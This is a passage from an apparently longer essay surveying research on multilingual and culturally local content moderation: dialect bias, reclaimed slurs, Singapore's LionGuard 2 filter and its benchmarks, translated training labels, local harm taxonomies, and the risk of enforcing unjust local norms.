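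Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on five datasets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, substantially reduced wrong flags on AAE by training a classifier to ignore signs of dialect. But Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used open model still rated AAE 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average.

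### Slurs that a group has reclaimed

Some words are an attack from one speaker and a term of pride or affection from another. HateCheck, a public test suite, contrasts an insult aimed at "a queer like you" with the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights." Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that the first four models tested on HateCheck correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless swearing. The models had probably seen plenty of friendly swearing in training and very few friendly slurs.

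Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two recent language models built for moderation. In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful texts from harmless ones that looked similar. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi typed in Latin letters.

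One remedy is to have members of the group concerned label the posts. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) did this for 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQIA+ people or women. The labellers hardly agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Only six to nine people labelled each slur, all recruited through networks of AI researchers, and the posts gave little sign of who was speaking. A broader panel with more context might agree more, but belonging to a group doesn't give people a shared view of slurs against it.

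In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight moderation and general-purpose models against the majority verdicts from this dataset. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for the n-word. Part of the failure must come from the verdicts themselves, since a majority vote is unreliable when the people voting barely agree. But unreliable verdicts can't explain why WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every post that used a slur in a reclaimed sense as harmful.

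### LionGuard 2 and everyday speech in Singapore

Singapore offers a well-documented attempt to build local labels from the start. People there often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in one sentence, and Singlish, the local English-based creole, has its own slang. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, describe a filter that the government's technology agency built for this kind of text and uses in its own services. (The agency, GovTech Singapore, updated versions called 2.1 and 2-lite in November 2025.)

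The category scheme has six harms, four of them with two levels of severity:

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory | Hate speech |
| Sexual | Not for minors | Not for all ages |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of it | Action or suicide |
| Misconduct | Not socially acceptable | Illegal |
| Insults | No levels | No levels |
| Physical violence | No levels | No levels |

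The levels let a children's service and an adult forum use the same labels with different rules. Of the entries in the table, "Not socially acceptable" varies most from place to place and from person to person.

The training set contains 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums, and another 2,098 are forum comments that a language model rewrote as questions to a chatbot. The remaining 3,776 come from public English datasets.

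Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, used language models for the labelling, but first checked which of them judged most like local people. Six people fluent in Singlish and six models labelled the same 50 examples. The researchers compared each model with each person, counting how often the model agreed with the other five people at least as well as that person did. A model that did so on 40 of the 50 examples would score 0.8 against that person, and its final score is the average over all six people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, and their kappa with the human consensus was between 0.68 and 0.72. Ties count as successes for the model, so easy examples raise the score, and 50 examples can't contain much of a country's slang.

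All three models then labelled the whole collection, and the team threw away every text on which the models disagreed. This worked better than majority voting, but it presumably removed many of the disputed comments that moderators most need help with.

A frozen OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers. A small network on top of it learns from the labels and takes about a minute to train on an ordinary processor. For each category with levels, the network gives one probability for level 1 and another for level 2. The level 2 probability can never be higher than the level 1 probability, because anything that counts as hate speech also counts as discriminatory. A separate output classifies the text as "safe" or "unsafe". In a pilot, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3 with a low-rank adapter took 16 hours on a specialised processor. LlamaGuard scored 89.8 on Singlish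 against 85.8 for the small network, but did slightly worse than the small network on the team's own test set.

### How good the results are

The main public test is RabakBench, which Chua and colleagues built from 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with OpenAI's public moderation test as an example of general English:

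| System | Singlish | Tamil | General English |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | Not supported | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 70.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 77.1 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 77.5 |

LionGuard 2 also scored highest in Chinese and Malay, with scores of 87.8 and 78.4, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language.

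The Singlish test favours LionGuard 2, which leads on it by a wide margin. The team that built LionGuard 2 also wrote the test, using the same categories and the same three models as labellers. About a fifth of the texts came from a search for mistakes made by five existing filters, including those of OpenAI, AWS and Azure. Because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, a program that flagged everything would score about 87.

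Another group's test gives a better idea of what LionGuard 2 adds. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries write safe and harmful prompts about local topics. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports several filters' results on the English versions of these prompts. On those about Singapore, LionGuard 2 scored 88.6 and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts, while OpenAI Moderation scored 66.2 and wrongly flagged none. But on a measure that ignores where each system sets its cut-off, OpenAI's tool was slightly ahead, at 97.7 against 96.7. It ranked the prompts well and missed harmful ones because its cut-off was too high. A developer should therefore try a lower cut-off on a few hundred local examples before building a new filter. These prompts were in ordinary English, however, and Singlish may well be harder.

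The evidence for local training data is stronger, because that comparison kept the classifier the same. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for the two together.

### What machine translation did to the labels

The team had no large collection of Tamil or Malay comments, so it tried having GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish ones. On the Tamil part of RabakBench, a classifier trained only on Singlish scored 50.9. Adding the Malay and Tamil translations lowered the score to 23.1, and training on Tamil translations alone gave 21.2. The finished LionGuard 2, which used no machine translations, reached 66.5.

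After reading some of the output, Tan and colleagues suspect that the model either softened toxic language or missed its context. Either error would make the label wrong as well as the translation. If a vicious Singlish insult becomes a mild Tamil complaint but keeps its "unsafe" label, the classifier learns that mild complaints are unsafe. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened. The embedding model's weakness in Tamil may also have made things worse.

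Chua and colleagues translated RabakBench itself more carefully, using the same GPT-4o mini. Over three rounds, language professionals first chose or wrote 20 example translations per language that kept the original's offensiveness. The prompt then included the examples most similar to each new text. Reviewers rated the resulting Chinese and Malay translations within 0.2 points of human-checked ones on a five-point scale. But the team copied the labels from the Singlish originals, which assumes that Tamil speakers would object to the same things.

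### Global and local harms

Translated prompts can't cover harms that are missing from the source prompts. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) and mark each as global or local. Global prompts are ones that people anywhere would recognise as harmful, such as a question about how many detergent capsules would be fatal. Recognising the harm in a local prompt takes cultural or historical knowledge. One example is a Filipino question about why the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the school system has left out, shouldn't be educated. Labellers marked 49% of the Filipino prompts and 19% of the Arabic ones as local.

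The researchers used some of the prompts to train an 8-billion-parameter model in six of the languages, with SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4 judged how many of its answers were harmful:

| Safety examples in training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Local examples were the most effective at reducing harm, even global harms. That is encouraging for anyone with a small budget for local data, but I wouldn't rely on a gap of three to five points here, because human judges rated 30.5% of one trained model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 rated 14.4% harmful. GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so the data combined native speakers' dangerous questions with an American model's judgments of good replies. In French, harmful answers to local prompts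 increased.

Harm data from elsewhere may not help much either. Tan and colleagues tried adding this dataset to LionGuard 2's training data but dropped it because it lowered their scores.

Later work mostly supports collecting local judgements. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only a weak connection between how models represent harm in English and in the languages it studied, whether the prompts were translated literally or adapted to the culture. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes fine-tuning on local annotators' preferences, which substantially reduced culturally harmful answers without making the model less useful.

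Knowledge of taboos seems to be a separate problem from language. Tasawong and colleagues also tested about 20 filters on requests for content about things one shouldn't do in a given country. Scores were about 36 points lower than on more general prompts, both in English and in the local languages, though some of that drop probably comes from the smaller share of harmful prompts in this part of the test. Telling a model with extensive Southeast Asian pretraining to consider the country's norms raised its score in local languages by 7.3 points, but the same instruction slightly lowered the local-language scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. This suggests that an instruction can't make up for norms a model never learned.

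### Restating the categories

If harms differ between places, the categories may need to change along with the examples. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, borrow the idea of "vernacularization" from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities take up human rights. In vernacularization, a community reworks a list of harms to fit its own life and can change what is on it, whereas in translation, specialists bring a finished list to a new setting.

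In the paper's example, a general scheme defines misinformation as false or misleading content that gives people false beliefs. The version for schools restates this as harms of "accuracy, authenticity and treatment", so labellers would also flag explanations based on reasoning that scholars have rejected, which the general scheme lets through. The consequences differ too, since a bad answer from an AI tutor can damage a pupil's trust in the teacher.

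Kennedy and Vargas Campos wrote the example themselves, and nobody has tested whether such a scheme produces a better model. They admit that the process is expensive and that communities with bad experiences of research may refuse to take part. Their general argument is still convincing. They would keep the general lists for law and policy. By their standard, LionGuard 2 is only partly local, because a government agency fitted the categories to its own needs.

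Other projects take their categories from institutions. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives each country 25 harm subcategories drawn from local bodies, platforms and law. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes ML-Bench, a benchmark based on regional regulations in 14 languages.

### When the local norm is unjust

Local norms can include laws that protect rulers from criticism, as well as a majority's view that contempt for a minority is common sense. A developer who labels data by those norms may end up enforcing them.

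*SEA-SafeguardBench* ran into a similar problem. Its guidelines asked for text to be appropriate to a country's traditions and regulations, but labellers disagreed about criticism of Thailand's royal family, which is not illegal, although insulting the family has legal consequences. Tasawong and colleagues sensibly added a "sensitive" label for items without a clear majority. Because existing filters only output "safe" or "harmful", sensitive requests were counted as safe and sensitive answers as harmful in the main results. Filters therefore scored higher for blocking answers that some of the country's own labellers found acceptable.

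Doing without local labels also harms people. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had done too little to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International later reported that Meta's moderation failed to catch content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

One safeguard is a common set of minimum rules that no local scheme may remove. A ban on threats of violence is an obvious candidate. The rules should also list speech that a filter must leave alone, such as peaceful criticism of a government, so that they also keep a country from banning too much. People outside the rich countries have good reason to ask who would write them. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that harmful acts, such as asking a child to keep a secret from her parents, are more alike across languages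 than harmful words are. That would be a promising basis for shared rules, but they present it as a hypothesis and haven't tested it.

Including minority labellers is another safeguard, provided their answers are also counted separately. If ten labellers in a hundred belong to the targeted group and all ten object to a comment, a majority vote can still pass it, but a separate count would show the objection. The labellers in *IYKYK* agreed so little, though, that such a count will often be split, and someone will have to decide how to handle those cases.

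Published rules and a right of appeal let people contest the decision. Chance and Chang found that they could steer only systems that take their policy from the prompt. When they prompted one of these, ShieldGemma, with a policy that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, so a person still needs to hear appeals. If the government that wrote an unjust rule also hears the appeals, publishing the rule mostly helps outsiders see what is going on.

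The music forum has an easier task because its staff can change their own rules. If they store factual labels separately from verdicts, they can drop an unfair rule without relabelling the comments.
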